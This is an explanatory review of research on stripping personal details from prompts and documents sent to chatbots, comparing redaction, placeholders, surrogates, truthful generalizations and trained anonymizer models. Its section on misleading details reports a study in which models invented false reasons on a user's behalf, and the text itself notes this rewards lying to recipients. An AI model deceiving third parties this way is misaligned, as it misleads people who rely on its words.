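The tests are also much weaker than the attack European regulators have in mind. The attackers had no search engine or background knowledge, and they had to produce the original wording. An attacker who guesses "heart specialist" for "paediatric cardiologist" has learned almost everything useful without matching that wording. Nobody tried to identify the person. The low rates show that these attackers rarely recovered the exact words the search removed, but they don't show that the prompts are anonymous.

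### Why models overshare when they have to predict

The search can't protect a live message to an untrusted chatbot, because it has to send that chatbot the original message to get an answer for comparison. A deployed model has to choose the actions in one pass, before anything leaves the user's device.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether models can predict the most private version of a message that would keep the quality of the answer. They gave eight of the nine models each message, its details and the available replacements, leaving out Qwen2.5-0.5B because it couldn't produce output in the required format. They then compared each prediction with the result of the search for GPT-5. Oversharing was the most common outcome across the tasks, and it was almost universal on MedQA.

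The models also tended strongly to abstract details rather than redact or retain them. On ShareGPT, GPT-5 redacted only 13.8% of the details, abstracted 55.7% and retained 30.5%, although the search had found that it could do without 85.7% of the details in open-ended prompts. Mistral Small abstracted 97.1% and Qwen2.5-7B 98.7%. Some models abstracted nearly all web addresses, email addresses and ID numbers, which are rarely useful in a vaguer form.

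The instructions had already told the models that redaction protects more than abstraction and that they should prefer it if quality didn't suffer. Removing those lines changed little on ShareGPT, and the researchers concluded that the preference for abstraction comes from the models themselves. On MedQA, however, deleting the clause about preferring stronger actions raised GPT-5's redactions from 54.6% to 82.8% of details. In Liu and colleagues' study, an untrained Qwen3-4B instructed to put privacy first removed more sensitive statements (54.5%) than it replaced (37.4%). Its prompts still leaked 52.6% of the sensitive material, partly because it had failed to spot many of the statements. Oversharing therefore looks like a more robust finding than the preference for abstraction, which varies with the model, the task and the wording.

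Newer models still reveal more than they are allowed to. In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*, Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma (2026) gave eleven models a person's profile, a writing task and, in most cases, a limit on how precisely the answer could describe one attribute, such as naming the country but not the state or city. The models broke the limit in 10% of the cases where they could. In 62% of those violations, the answer was more precise than permitted but less precise than the exact value, such as "California" for someone from San Francisco when only the country was allowed. Most violations never stated the value. One model, barred from revealing a person's occupation, wrote that they design individualized education programmes, which effectively identifies them as a special-education teacher.

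With no limit in place, the answers revealed the attribute in 38% of cases where the task didn't need it. The figure was 30.5% for GPT-5 and 42.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, up from 41.4% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.6. This benchmark tests what models put in their answers, while the search concerns what goes into a prompt, but both require much the same skill of telling which details a task needs.

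### Why this calls for training

A prompt can set a model's goal, but it can't easily specify how much information a particular chatbot can do without, because that depends on the chatbot's behaviour and appears nowhere in the message. The search produces labelled examples of what the chatbot can do without, and Zhou and colleagues propose using them to train a small model that runs on the user's own device. The trainer can run the search in advance on invented messages or on messages whose writers have consented.

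Studies published in 2026 suggest that training helps, although they took their labels from other sources and so don't test training on the search's own results. Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, marked each sensitive detail in a set of requests as needed or not needed for the task. They trained a three-billion-parameter rewriter on those labels and compared it with two prompted methods, PAPILLON and PUFT, each running on three different models. On medical questions, 4.2% of the trained model's rewrites leaked at least one unneeded detail, compared with 16.7 to 28.5% for PUFT and 46.7 to 62.7% for PAPILLON, depending on the model.

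On general requests the advantage was smaller. The trained model leaked in 8% of rewrites, while the prompted methods leaked in only 3% and 5% when run on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. However, the prompted methods also lost more of the details the task needed. These figures count only wording close to the original. When GPT-4o-mini also checked for details a reader could infer or combine, it flagged 68.4% of the trained model's rewrites and 70.4% of PUFT's. The trained model also invented a sensitive detail in 6.6% of rewrites, such as a pet Chihuahua in a question about a sick child.

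Research on agents gives clearer support. In *MINIM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score each element of a web page for sensitivity and for how much the task needs it, so that the agent's remote server receives only what passes. Weighted by sensitivity and length, the trained model let through 10.1% of the sensitive content that the task didn't need, while seven prompted models let through 19.4 to 31.2%. The largest prompted model, Llama 3.3 70B, let through the most. The comparison favored the trained model because its training and test labels came from the same annotation scheme, although the prompted models were given the scheme's rubric. Deletion was also less safe here than in chat prompts, because an agent can't fill in a form field that has been removed. When the researchers turned every abstraction into a deletion, the share of necessary buttons and input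 fields that survived fell from 99.3% to 96.5%.

A related experiment in *Less Is Personal* (2026) gives some idea of how close a trained model can get to a true minimum. The researchers trained a selector to choose which parts of a user's profile a model needs to personalize its answers. For small cases, with six candidate items and room for at most four, they also tried all 517 possible selections and orderings. The selector made the same decision about when to stop as this exhaustive search in 83.7% of cases, and its selection was good enough in 81.8%.

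### How far to trust the measured minimum

Some predictions in Zhou and colleagues' experiment were more private than the search's result and still passed the usefulness test, especially on open-ended prompts. The search had therefore missed the true minimum in those cases. A trainer can use its results as good labels, but more private versions that pass the test may exist.

The search also covers only the details that GPT-4o has detected using a list of twelve categories. It therefore has the same weakness as other methods that rely on fixed lists, and could leave "the only" in the doctor's message.

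GPT-4o's pass-or-fail judgments determine where the search stops, so its mistakes become errors in the labels. The researchers compared 150 of these judgments with those of 75 people. Agreement was about 69% where at least three in five annotators agreed with each other and about 94% where all of them did. A travel request in Zhou and colleagues' conference slides shows what can go wrong. The stripped version that passes keeps "Yosemite National Park" but drops both January dates. The resulting itinerary could cover every point in the request and still suit July better than midwinter.

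The strict standard seems to work on average. In a test with 90 people, 32.6% of judgements favoured the answer to the original prompt, 30.5% favoured the answer to the stripped one, and the rest found no difference. When the researchers let the judge's score drop by one point out of ten, 42.5% favoured the answer to the original and 26.6% the answer to the stripped prompt. Users will probably notice if a trainer loosens the standard even slightly to gain privacy.

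The multiple-choice results are the most doubtful. The researchers kept only questions that all nine models, including the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B, had answered correctly five times out of five. This ensured that any later mistake came from the stripping, but it also selected easy questions. Both question sets are public, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may have seen them in training and recognised a question from what was left of it.

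Medical questions without that filter seem to need much more information. In Huang and colleagues' study, a seven-billion-parameter model working with GPT-4o got 62% of the medical questions right when the trained rewriter passed on 71% of the needed details, and 49% when a prompted rewriter passed on 28%. A figure such as 97% redaction is therefore weak evidence of what a doctor could leave out of a real consultation.

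All nine response models are now well behind the best ones. If the trend in the table continues, current models need even less information, but the later studies didn't rerun the search. Labels made for an older, weaker chatbot would probably keep more than current models need, which reduces privacy somewhat but shouldn't make the answers worse.

The last limit is that GPT-4o writes only one abstraction for each detail in advance, and the search can't use any others. In the doctor's case, the search kept one full date and reduced the other to a year. "Fifteen months into a three-year lease" would answer the question just as well without revealing either date, but the search can't produce it because it replaces each date separately.

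## Choosing what to put in place of a removed detail

An editor has more options than Zhou and colleagues' search had. These options differ in what they reveal and in whether they keep the text true. The table applies six of them to a sentence based on the doctor's message: "I'm 47 and the only paediatric cardiologist in Elvesund, Norway."

| Replacement | Result | What a reader can still infer | What the rent question loses | Still true? |
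|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | I'm ___ and the only ___ in ___. | She is the only one of something, and she is hiding what | The country | Yes |
| Typed placeholder | I'm AGE and the only OCCUPATION in CITY, COUNTRY. | The same, plus the kind of detail behind each gap | The country | Yes |
| More general truth | I'm a doctor in Norway. | Her profession and country | Nothing | Yes |
| Realistic surrogate | I'm 52 and the only eye surgeon in Granvåg, Norway. | Her country, and that nobody else in town does her job | Nothing | No |
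| Misleading value | I'm in Norway, in my first job since leaving school. | Her country, and wrongly that she is young and earns little | Nothing | No, on purpose |
| Full rewrite | I rent a home in Norway. | Her country | Nothing | Yes, if the editor invents nothing |

Surrogates and misleading values are both false. An editor can use any plausible value as a surrogate, but picks a misleading value to push the reader towards a particular wrong conclusion, such as that the person has a low income.

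The surrogate in the table works because it keeps the country. Software that swaps one place for another without checking the question might have changed the doctor's location to Leeds, and the chatbot would then have explained English tenancy law. If the location had been left blank, the chatbot might at least have asked which country she lives in.

### Blanks and placeholders

How much placeholders reduce a model's accuracy depends on the task. In *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) replaced names, places, dates and similar details with type labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still classified film reviews as positive or negative with 95.5% accuracy, against 95.8% on the originals. On a puzzle about people who keep swapping objects, its accuracy fell from 100% to 4.8%, because everyone in the puzzle was now called NAME. When the researchers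 kept the names and masked only places, organisations and dates, its accuracy was 93%.

Numbered placeholders distinguish one person or place from another without revealing who or what they are. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, replaced every "London" in a document with "location 1" and every "Berlin" with "location 2". On GPT-4o mini, methods that kept entities distinct did significantly better than replacing every entity with "[REDACTED]". Telling the model that the text was anonymized made no discernible difference.

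Replacing details with numbered placeholders can still hurt performance substantially. On a test that requires finding facts in retrieved documents, the five models lost between 22 and 47 percentage points. The more capable models generally lost the most across the study's eleven tests, which seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger models need less information. But Zhou and colleagues' search put back whatever the task needed, while Deußer and colleagues replaced every detail their software found. When questions become unanswerable, a model that could answer most of them loses more points than one that could answer only a few.

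Placeholders also show that somebody has edited the text. If the software misses a name, a reader will know it is real because the other names are labels.

### Realistic surrogates

A missed name is much harder to spot among surrogates because it looks like the false names around it. This is the best privacy argument for using surrogates, but they have to be convincing. *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026), a study of clinical text in seven languages, warns that poor surrogates can help an attacker tell real identifiers from fake ones. Small models can produce very poor ones. Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model three fixed examples of good replacements, and it copied those replacements regardless of the input. They fixed this by varying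 the examples from message to message.

*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program of the same name that runs on the user's computer. It replaces names, addresses, account numbers and similar details with surrogates, which are random false values of the same type. It then sends the message to the chatbot and puts the originals back into the reply. Jathanna tested the surrogates against an attacker, Claude Haiku, which was told that a program had replaced details and which types it had replaced. Across 100 messages containing 196 such details, the attacker recovered none from the versions with surrogates and three (1.53%, one name and two places) from the versions with visible placeholders.

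This is weak evidence that surrogates are safer. Zero recoveries in 196 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, which is the rate measured for placeholders. If the two methods leaked equally, all three recoveries would still come from placeholders about one time in eight. Details in the same message also aren't independent, so the effective sample is smaller than 196. The test messages were synthetic, so the attacker had no real people to look up.

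A random surrogate has no statistical relationship to the value it replaced, so Jathanna argues that a stronger attacker would do no better. But the rest of the message is still real, and it is the same whether the program inserts a surrogate or a placeholder. If the program changes only the doctor's name, "the only paediatric cardiologist in Elvesund" still identifies her. Jathanna acknowledges this limit, with the example of a message from the only radiologist at a regional hospital.

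The measured gain in usefulness is larger. On BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts, messages with surrogates scored 94.85% similarity to the originals, and messages with placeholders scored 81.59%. But this measure is indirect because it compares the messages rather than the chatbot's answers to them. A message that changes the doctor's location to Leeds could score well and still lead the chatbot to give her the wrong law.

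### The same documents with surrogates and placeholders

The preprint *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) gives a much better comparison. It measured detection, usefulness and re-identification on the same documents: 400 German hospital discharge letters, the 1,268 court judgments in Pilán and colleagues' benchmark, 5,994 news and other texts, and 58,636 emails from the energy company Enron. Each document had an original version, a version with surrogates and a version with placeholders such as [PERSON]. The two edited versions replaced exactly the same words, so any difference between them came from the type of replacement.

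In one attack, a language model saw a marked mention of a person and had to pick the right name from a list of ten, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. On the court judgments, the model was right 99.5% of the time with the original text, 34% with placeholders and 11% with surrogates. On the news and other texts, it was right 63% of the time with placeholders and 29% with surrogates. On the discharge letters, it was close to chance with both, at 12% with placeholders and 8.5% with surrogates.

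The researchers suggest that surrogates did better partly because the attacker was relying on memory. The judgments and news texts are public, so the model may have seen them in training. It can fill in a placeholder from memory, but a false name interferes with its recall. An attacker can get around this by replacing every surrogate with [PERSON]. When the researchers did this to the judgments and news texts, the result was identical to the placeholder version. Just telling the model about the surrogates raised its success on the judgments from 11% to 16.5%. Surrogates therefore mostly protect against an attacker who doesn't take these steps.

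Neither type of replacement was consistently more useful. Software that sorts the parts of a discharge letter into sections scored 0.749 on the originals, and its score fell by 0.072 with surrogates and 0.038 with placeholders. Software that labels names agreed with its own output on the original letters far more often with surrogates (0.611) than with placeholders (0.004). The placeholder figure is so low mostly because this software never labels [PERSON] as a name.

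Replacing too many words did more damage than choosing the wrong type of replacement. The researchers used 15 detectors to find identifying details. The name-labelling score for court judgments with surrogates was 0.478 when any one detector could trigger a replacement, and 0.898 when at least eight had to agree. Extracting medications from the discharge letters scored 0.371 on the originals and 0.364 under the stricter rule, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

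But strict rules miss more names, and missed names were the main source of leaks. For privacy, the researchers recommend replacing anything that any of 13 detectors flags. In the letters, this missed just one of 2,800 mentions of a person but altered about 13% of the ordinary words. In the emails, it missed 152 names. An attack that matches people by the words around their names ranked the right person first 71.98% of the time in the original emails and 0.93% after replacement, or 3.94% if the attacker could train on labelled examples. Requiring just two detectors to agree missed 1,816 names and raised the attack's success rate without labelled examples from 0.93% to 5.09%. In a newsletter post about the study, Maier (2026) concludes that developers should focus on finding more of the identifying details rather than on cleverer replacement.

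That advice is sound for names, but the clinical results are less reassuring than they look. The hospital letters had already been de-identified, so the researchers inserted false names to test the method. Even with those names visible, the matching attack succeeded only 2.73% of the time, so its near-zero success afterwards is weak evidence of protection. The researchers also left all dates in place and warn that anyone releasing such letters would need to shift them.

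Surrogates are also hard to keep consistent. The system gave "Dr. Weber" and "weber" the same surrogate but treated "Kay Weber" as somebody else. In the emails, a person's surrogate changed between documents 37.7% of the time. A researcher following one patient through several years of letters would lose track of that patient.

### Generalizations that stay true

*Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues, 2024) describes INTACT, a method that tries to replace a detail with the most specific true phrase that doesn't let an attacker guess the original. A language model first writes five replacements, ordered from specific to general. For "paediatric cardiologist", these might be "heart specialist", "hospital doctor", "doctor", "health worker" and "professional". The model then acts as an attacker, reading the whole edited document with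 one of the replacements in place and making five guesses at the original. INTACT picks the most specific replacement for which every guess is wrong. If the attacker guesses the original for all five replacements, INTACT uses a label such as ORGANISATION 2. Names and code numbers always get numbered labels.

In the researchers' example, the method replaced "Catholic" with "Monotheist" rather than "Christian" because the model could no longer guess the original from "Monotheist". On the court judgments, it used the most specific replacement for 53% of details and fell back on the label for about 22%.

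INTACT chooses from more phrases than Zhou and colleagues' search did, but it doesn't take the text's purpose into account. It keeps as much information as it safely can, so it would reveal to the chatbot that the tenant is a doctor, even though answering the rent question doesn't require it. That makes it better suited to text for publication than to a single request.

The researchers compared INTACT with a feature of Microsoft's anonymization tool Presidio that uses GPT-3.5 to write replacements. A human rater found 93.2% of INTACT's replacements truthful, against 19.7% of Presidio's. The researchers also used 127 test judgments to measure how well each method preserved the documents' grouping by content and how often a trained attacker matched a judgment to the right person.

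| Replacement | Grouping preserved (100% = identical) | People correctly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 30.2% | 11.0% |
| Type labels | 64.2% | 13.4% |
| Presidio's surrogates | 66.0% | 11.8% |
| INTACT | 80.0% | 12.6% |

Of the 127 people, 14 were exposed after deletion, 15 after Presidio, 16 after INTACT and 17 after type labels, so the differences in the last column are tiny. INTACT's advantage in usefulness is much clearer than any difference in risk. However, the attacker was a small model trained on public documents, and an attacker with a search engine might do better against details that are still true. Zhou and colleagues' attackers also guessed abstracted details more often than deleted ones.

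The method is slow because it runs an attack on the whole document for every candidate. Writing the candidates for the 127 judgments took about three hours on a single graphics card, and the attacks took 15 to 20 times as long.

### Misleading details, and who relies on them

*IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that writes false clues into a text. One model guesses a trait of the writer, such as income, and explains its reasoning. A second model uses that explanation to rewrite the text so that it suggests a chosen wrong value, such as a low income instead of a middle one. The two steps repeat until the guess is wrong, which usually takes one round.

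On 525 synthetic conversations, the rewriting cut an attacker's accuracy across eight traits from 71.2% to 7.2%. On 196 real Reddit posts and comments, accuracy fell from 73% to 12.8%. The researchers also ran the method from *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), which forbids inventing details. Its instructions allow changing "my husband and I" to "my partner and I" but not to "my wife and I". With that method, the attacker's accuracy was 43.2% on the synthetic conversations and 40.8% on the Reddit texts.

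An automated judge gave IncogniText's Reddit rewrites, which contain false clues, 87.5% for usefulness and gave truthful rewrites 98%. The difference was partly because the judge counted the false clues as hallucinations. Frikha and colleagues reply that the writer wants those clues and needs them to fool the attacker.

An attacker who knows about the method might not take the text at face value, as the attack in these tests did. For instance, if the rewritten text always points to the wrong sex, the attacker can reverse the guess. Choosing the target at random from all the values, including the true one, would prevent this, but some texts would then point to the true value.

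The main argument against false replacements comes from INTACT, which says they can lead to serious misinterpretations in medicine and law, for example if "broken arm" becomes "bird flu". It reports a milder case in the court judgments, where Presidio changed Turkish, Polish and British applicants into Brazilian, Canadian and Mexican ones. Anyone using those files to study whether nationality affects verdicts would get meaningless results, with no warning in the text.

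*Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest recent evidence for replacing private details with false ones. Seven models wrote replies for a user with something to hide, such as an employee who needs time off for a job interview elsewhere. The models left the reason out, made it vague or invented another one, and then answered two rounds of ordinary follow-up questions. On a combined measure of privacy and usefulness, invented reasons scored 0.764, leaving the reason out scored 0.730, no protection scored 0.694 and vagueness scored 0.664. The follow-up questions weakened vague replies the most, raising the share of private details an attacker could name exactly by 11.8 percentage points, compared with 3.9 points for invented reasons.

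However, for all seven models, leaving the reason out leaked less than inventing one. Inventing a reason got a higher combined score because the replies were more useful, but the usefulness score measured whether the user got what they wanted and the recipient was satisfied, not whether the recipient had been told the truth. Rewarding this behaviour teaches a model to lie convincingly to people on the user's behalf.

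The harm a false detail can do depends on who will rely on it. A false name does no harm if the user's own computer swaps it back before anyone reads the reply. A false age in a forum post may be harmless in a question about rent, but not in one about a drug dose. Invented facts don't belong in a medical record, a court file or a research dataset, because later readers can't tell which facts to distrust. Surrogate names are easier to defend there if the publisher says they are false.

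Full rewrites need a separate check, because a model that changes every sentence can accidentally invent something. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), human raters compared the original with the rewrite, with the changes highlighted, and said whether the rewrite had made anything false. Statements that were broader but still correct counted as true.

### Putting the real values back

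If the doctor asks a chatbot to write to her landlord, the finished letter must include her real name, even though the chatbot doesn't need it. SurrogateShield restores the name using an encrypted table of real and false values kept on her computer. *Prϵϵmpt*, a paper by Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues for a February 2026 security conference, describes a system called Preempt that restores it without a table.

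Preempt first labels the sensitive values in a prompt and sorts them into two groups. One group includes names, card numbers and phone numbers, for which the chatbot normally needs only something in the right format. Preempt encrypts these values with a secret key but keeps their format, so the US social security number 055-46-6168 might become 569-83-4469. It then uses the same key to decrypt the values in the chatbot's reply.

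Replacements work better when they keep the exact format of the original values. In a test where GPT-4 had to look up facts in 31 short documents, all the answers were right when the values were encrypted in a way that kept their format. Only 71% were right when random strings replaced the values, and 77% when the replacements had the wrong format, such as eight digits for a five-digit postcode.

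The second group contains numbers the chatbot has to reason with, such as ages and salaries. Preempt adds random noise to these, with small changes more likely than large ones, so a monthly salary of $12,000 might become $11,500. A privacy setting controls the amount of noise. On questions about company finances, GPT-4o's median error was zero with the original figures, 2.4% at the least private setting reported, and 40% at the most private.

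Noise would often be harmless in the rent question. Changing "fifteen months" to "seventeen" wouldn't affect the answer, but if it became "thirty-one", the chatbot might say that the landlord can reset the rent to the current market level.

Restoration can fail in several ways. Preempt can't undo the noise, so an answer calculated from a changed salary stays slightly wrong. Related numbers, such as an age and a birth year, can also stop matching if Preempt changes them separately without accounting for the link between them. If its detector misses a false name in the reply, that name stays. If the chatbot mentions a name that was never in the prompt, such as a lawyer it recommends, Preempt may "decrypt" that name into a different one. Users can prevent this last error by giving Preempt the original prompt along with the reply.

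If SurrogateShield calls somebody "Jonathon Reed" and the chatbot writes just "Reed", a lookup in the table may miss it and leave the false surname in the reply. Searching for every part of a false name would be risky too, because a program looking for parts of "Ashley Wise" might also change "Ashley County".

Preempt's encryption comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it covers only the values that Preempt finds, not what the rest of the text reveals.

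### Matching the replacement to the use

| Use | What to put in | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A question that doesn't need the detail | Nothing, in a sentence rewritten to close the gap | That the answer doesn't change |
| A text in which several people play different parts | Numbered placeholders | That each person keeps the same number |
| A question that depends on part of the detail, such as the country | A more general truth | That an attacker can't guess the original |
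| A letter or translation written by an outside chatbot | Surrogates in the same format, swapped back on the user's device | That no false value remains in the result |
| A calculation | The true number, or a noisy one if a rough answer will do | That the noise doesn't cross a legal or medical threshold |
| Published medical, legal or research text | True generalizations, with numbered placeholders or openly declared surrogates for names | How many real names the software missed |
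| An anonymous personal post | A truthful full rewrite, with misleading clues only if the writer wants them and nobody will rely on them | That the rewrite adds no accidental falsehoods |
| A message to somebody who will act on it | An omission, or a general truth if the recipient needs a reason | How it holds up under follow-up questions |

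## Training on examples of well-stripped text

A model can learn to make these choices by imitating examples. The simplest examples mark the personal details in a text and leave the wording alone. Richer ones show a finished rewrite, or two rewrites with the better one marked. A model learns more from these, but a person or another model has to write and rank the rewrites.

### Marking the details

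OpenAI trained Privacy Filter on labeled text. According to the model card, a technical description published with the filter in April (OpenAI, 2026), the company started with a small language model trained to predict the next word. It replaced the part that chooses words with one that labels each token (a word or part of a word), and let the model read the text on both sides of the token. Some of the training texts were public and some were synthetic. A GPT-5 model labeled the public texts that lacked labels. For the synthetic texts, OpenAI varied the format of personal details, placed them in natural sentences and discarded examples that failed automatic checks.

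The finished filter can run on a laptop, so the text never has to leave the user's machine. Its eight categories are narrower than they sound. For example, a date counts only if it identifies a private person, as a date of birth does, and an address only if it belongs to a private person.

For each token, the filter estimates the probability of 33 labels. One label means ordinary text. Each of the eight categories of personal detail has four more, which mark the beginning, middle or end of a detail, or a detail that is one token long. A decoder then picks the most probable valid sequence of labels, so an address can't have a middle without a beginning. Users can adjust the decoder to flag more or less text. Flagging more catches more personal details (higher recall) but tends to mask more ordinary text (lower precision).

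On PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six languages, the filter had 94.0% precision and 98.0% recall. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 96.0%. OpenAI also reports an F1 score of 97.4% after correcting for labels missing from the benchmark. That correction covered only details the filter had already flagged, so it could only raise the score.

The filter did much worse on SPY, a synthetic set of medical and legal questions, with an F1 of 54.5%, partly because SPY counts only the questioner's own details as personal, while the filter also flags other people's. Fine-tuning on a tenth of SPY's training data raised the score to 96.2%. A small number of examples can therefore teach the filter a new rule, provided they follow it consistently.

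Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the filter on 32 benchmarks without fine-tuning it. On English customer-support messages, its F1 was 0.975 for email addresses, 0.394 for names and 0.304 for postal addresses. Names and postal addresses vary across cultures more than email addresses do. An older multilingual model needed about 500 labelled examples to overtake the filter on synthetic English text, and about 100 in French, German and Spanish.

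The evidence on other scripts conflicts. Uppala found F1 scores of 0.03 for Ukrainian and 0.04 for Farsi, while OpenAI reports about 0.90 for Russian and 0.88 for Arabic. Uppala used news and encyclopedia text, which is full of public figures whose names the filter is supposed to leave alone, and OpenAI used synthetic text full of private details. Uppala's scores probably understate how well the filter works on private messages, but it scored 0.40 in English on the same benchmark, so some of the drop seems to come from the language or script. Neither tested Norwegian, but in Danish, a close relative, the filter scored 0.534 on customer-support messages, against 0.596 in English.

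OpenAI's own stress tests show that the filter relies on nearby clues. Recall was 86% when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before the detail, 71% when the phrase came afterwards, and 58% when there was no phrase. Recall was 67% for numbers spelled out in words. In another test, the writer announced that "marigold" would stand for an electricity account number and gave the number later. The further the number was from the announcement, the more often the filter missed it.

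Better detection wouldn't let the filter account for a message's purpose. OpenAI illustrates the filter with an email confirming that a product launch is scheduled for 18 September 2026. The masked version replaces the date with "[PRIVATE_DATE]", which removes the one fact the email was sent to confirm. The filter receives only the text, without its purpose or recipient, so it must treat a date the same way whether or not the task depends on it. Users also can't change its labelling rule with an instruction; they have to fine-tune it further. OpenAI presents the filter as a way to find candidate details and leaves decisions about them to the surrounding system.

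### Rewrites from an attacker and an editor

Examples of finished rewrites can teach a model to replace "Elvesund" with "Norway", which labels alone can't. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* introduced one way to produce them, called adversarial anonymization. An attacker model infers the writer's traits from a text and explains each guess. An editor model uses these guesses to change the words that revealed the traits. The attacker then reads the new version without seeing the old one, and the loop repeats until the attacker can't infer anything or a set number of rounds is reached.

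Here is an invented first round on the doctor's message, after an editor has removed her name:

| Trait | Attacker's guess | Clue | Editor's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 47 | She states it | "in my forties" |
| Occupation | Paediatric cardiologist | She states it | "a medical job" |
| Location | Elvesund, Norway | She states it | "a small place in Norway" |
| Income | High | Hospital specialists earn well | None beyond the vaguer job |

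The message now begins "I'm in my forties with a medical job in a small place in Norway." In the second round, the attacker can still guess her approximate age, income and country, so the editor might cut the opening to "I rent a home in Norway." In the third round, the attacker can guess only the country. Location is on the list of traits to hide, so the editor deletes "Norway", which is needed to answer the rent question. The loop is much better than Privacy Filter at detecting what a text implies, but it isn't given the task either.

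The researchers tested the loop on 426 real Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 as both attacker and editor. A separate run of GPT-4 then guessed the writers' traits. It was right 86.7% of the time on the original texts and 66.3% after Microsoft's Azure tool had masked them. After three rounds of the loop it was right 45.3% of the time, and after five rounds 41.6%. Texts edited without the attacker's feedback revealed more after five rounds than texts edited with it did after two.

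In a study, 50 participants said they would use 93% of the loop's rewrites in place of the original text, compared with 37% of Azure's.

Some guesses don't depend on anything an editor can reasonably remove. In one case, GPT-4 correctly guessed that a writer discussing shades of lipstick was a woman, even after the editor had removed every mention of her sex. Hiding her sex would have meant changing the subject of the text. The loop was much better at hiding cities than countries. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the city 1.3% of the time and the country 46.1% of the time. Hiding the city better than the country would suit the rent question, but only by luck, since the loop was meant to hide both.

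### Teaching a small model to do the same

When GPT-4 fills both roles in the loop, the user has to send the unedited message to an outside company to make it private. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (Kim, Jeon and Shin, 2025) uses the loop to train a model small enough to run locally. The method, called SEAL, is a form of distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. The larger model, GPT-4o, processed only texts by invented people.

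GPT-4o played attacker and editor for up to three rounds on each text. It also scored each version for readability, for how well it kept the meaning, and for whether it added anything new. This produced a series of versions of each text, with the attacker's guesses and an average usefulness score for each version. SEAL then looks for pairs in which a later version is more private and no less useful:

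> (*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) where *i* < *j*, *p*(*x*ⱼ) > *p*(*x*ᵢ) and *u*(*x*ⱼ) ≥ *u*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the earlier and later versions, *u* is the usefulness score and *p* is privacy. A version is more private if the attacker guesses fewer traits correctly. If two versions tie, the more private one is the one where the attacker's average confidence in those guesses is lower.

With invented scores, the doctor's message might produce this series:

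| Version | Opening | Traits guessed | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | I'm 47 and the only paediatric cardiologist in Elvesund, Norway. | 4 | 1.00 |
| 1 | I'm in my forties with a medical job in a small place in Norway. | 3 | 0.90 |
| 2 | I rent a home in Norway. | 1 | 0.92 |
| 3 | I rent a home. | 0 | 0.85 |

Only versions 1 and 2 form a pair. Version 2 hides more than version 1 and reads more smoothly, so supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the small model to turn version 1 into version 2. Version 3 is the most private but also the least useful, so it is never used as a target. The original rarely appears in these pairs because GPT-4o compares it with itself and normally gives it the maximum score, which a rewrite would have to match to be paired with it.

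The original does appear in the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO). Each DPO example consists of an input and two later versions of it, one of which is more private and at least as useful. Given version 0, the model learns to prefer version 2 to version 1. It does so by minimizing this loss:

> −log σ( β [ log(π(*w*|*x*) / π₀(*w*|*x*)) − log(π(*l*|*x*) / π₀(*l*|*x*)) ] )

In this formula, *x* is the input, *w* is the better rewrite and *l* is the worse one. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a rewrite, and π₀ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy from the end of SFT. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to differences from the frozen copy. The loss falls when the model raises the better rewrite's probability, relative to the frozen copy, by more than it raises the worse one's.

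SFT also teaches the small model to infer personal traits from text and score the text's usefulness. It can then run the whole loop on its own, acting as both attacker and judge.

Kim and colleagues tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on comments from 25 invented people it hadn't seen in training. GPT-4 correctly guessed 62.5% of the people's traits from the original comments and 43.4% after GPT-4o edited them. When the Llama model edited them instead, GPT-4 guessed 39.1% after one round and 26.3% after three. On a harder set, where the clues were more deeply embedded in the text, the Llama model needed two rounds to beat GPT-4o.

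The usefulness score understates how much meaning the text lost. It fell only from 0.931 after one round to 0.862 after three, because it averages three measures and readability stayed close to perfect. The score for meaning fell from 0.831 to 0.665. In one example, the small model had to hide that the writer of "Debugging life like it's faulty code!" was a software developer. It wrote "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!", which hides the job but also loses the joke.

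The results of adding DPO to SFT are mixed, although the researchers say it consistently improved on SFT alone. When the ranking took the attacker's confidence into account, DPO reduced the share of traits guessed from 45.8% to 37.9%. When the ranking ignored confidence but training was otherwise identical, the share rose slightly, from 46.0% to 46.4%. A plausible reason is that ranking texts only by the number of traits guessed leaves many ties, so the preference pairs don't capture smaller improvements.

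### Knowing when to stop

A user could also skip the training and run the original loop on a small local model. *Look Twice before You Leap* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that this removes far too much. A small attacker model often reports imaginary or trivial leaks, which the researchers call "ghost leaks", and the editor removes the words behind them. One test post described a home office in a Dublin flat with so many screens that it looked like NASA's control centre. After repeated rounds, the post began "Ah, yes, the space I'm in now closely resembles a space."

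RLAA gives the same local model a third role, the arbitrator, on the idea that a small model is better at checking a claim than at making one. The arbitrator rates each reported leak as high, medium, low or invalid. On texts with many traits to hide, only high and medium leaks reach the editor. If no leaks are left for the editor, the loop stops.

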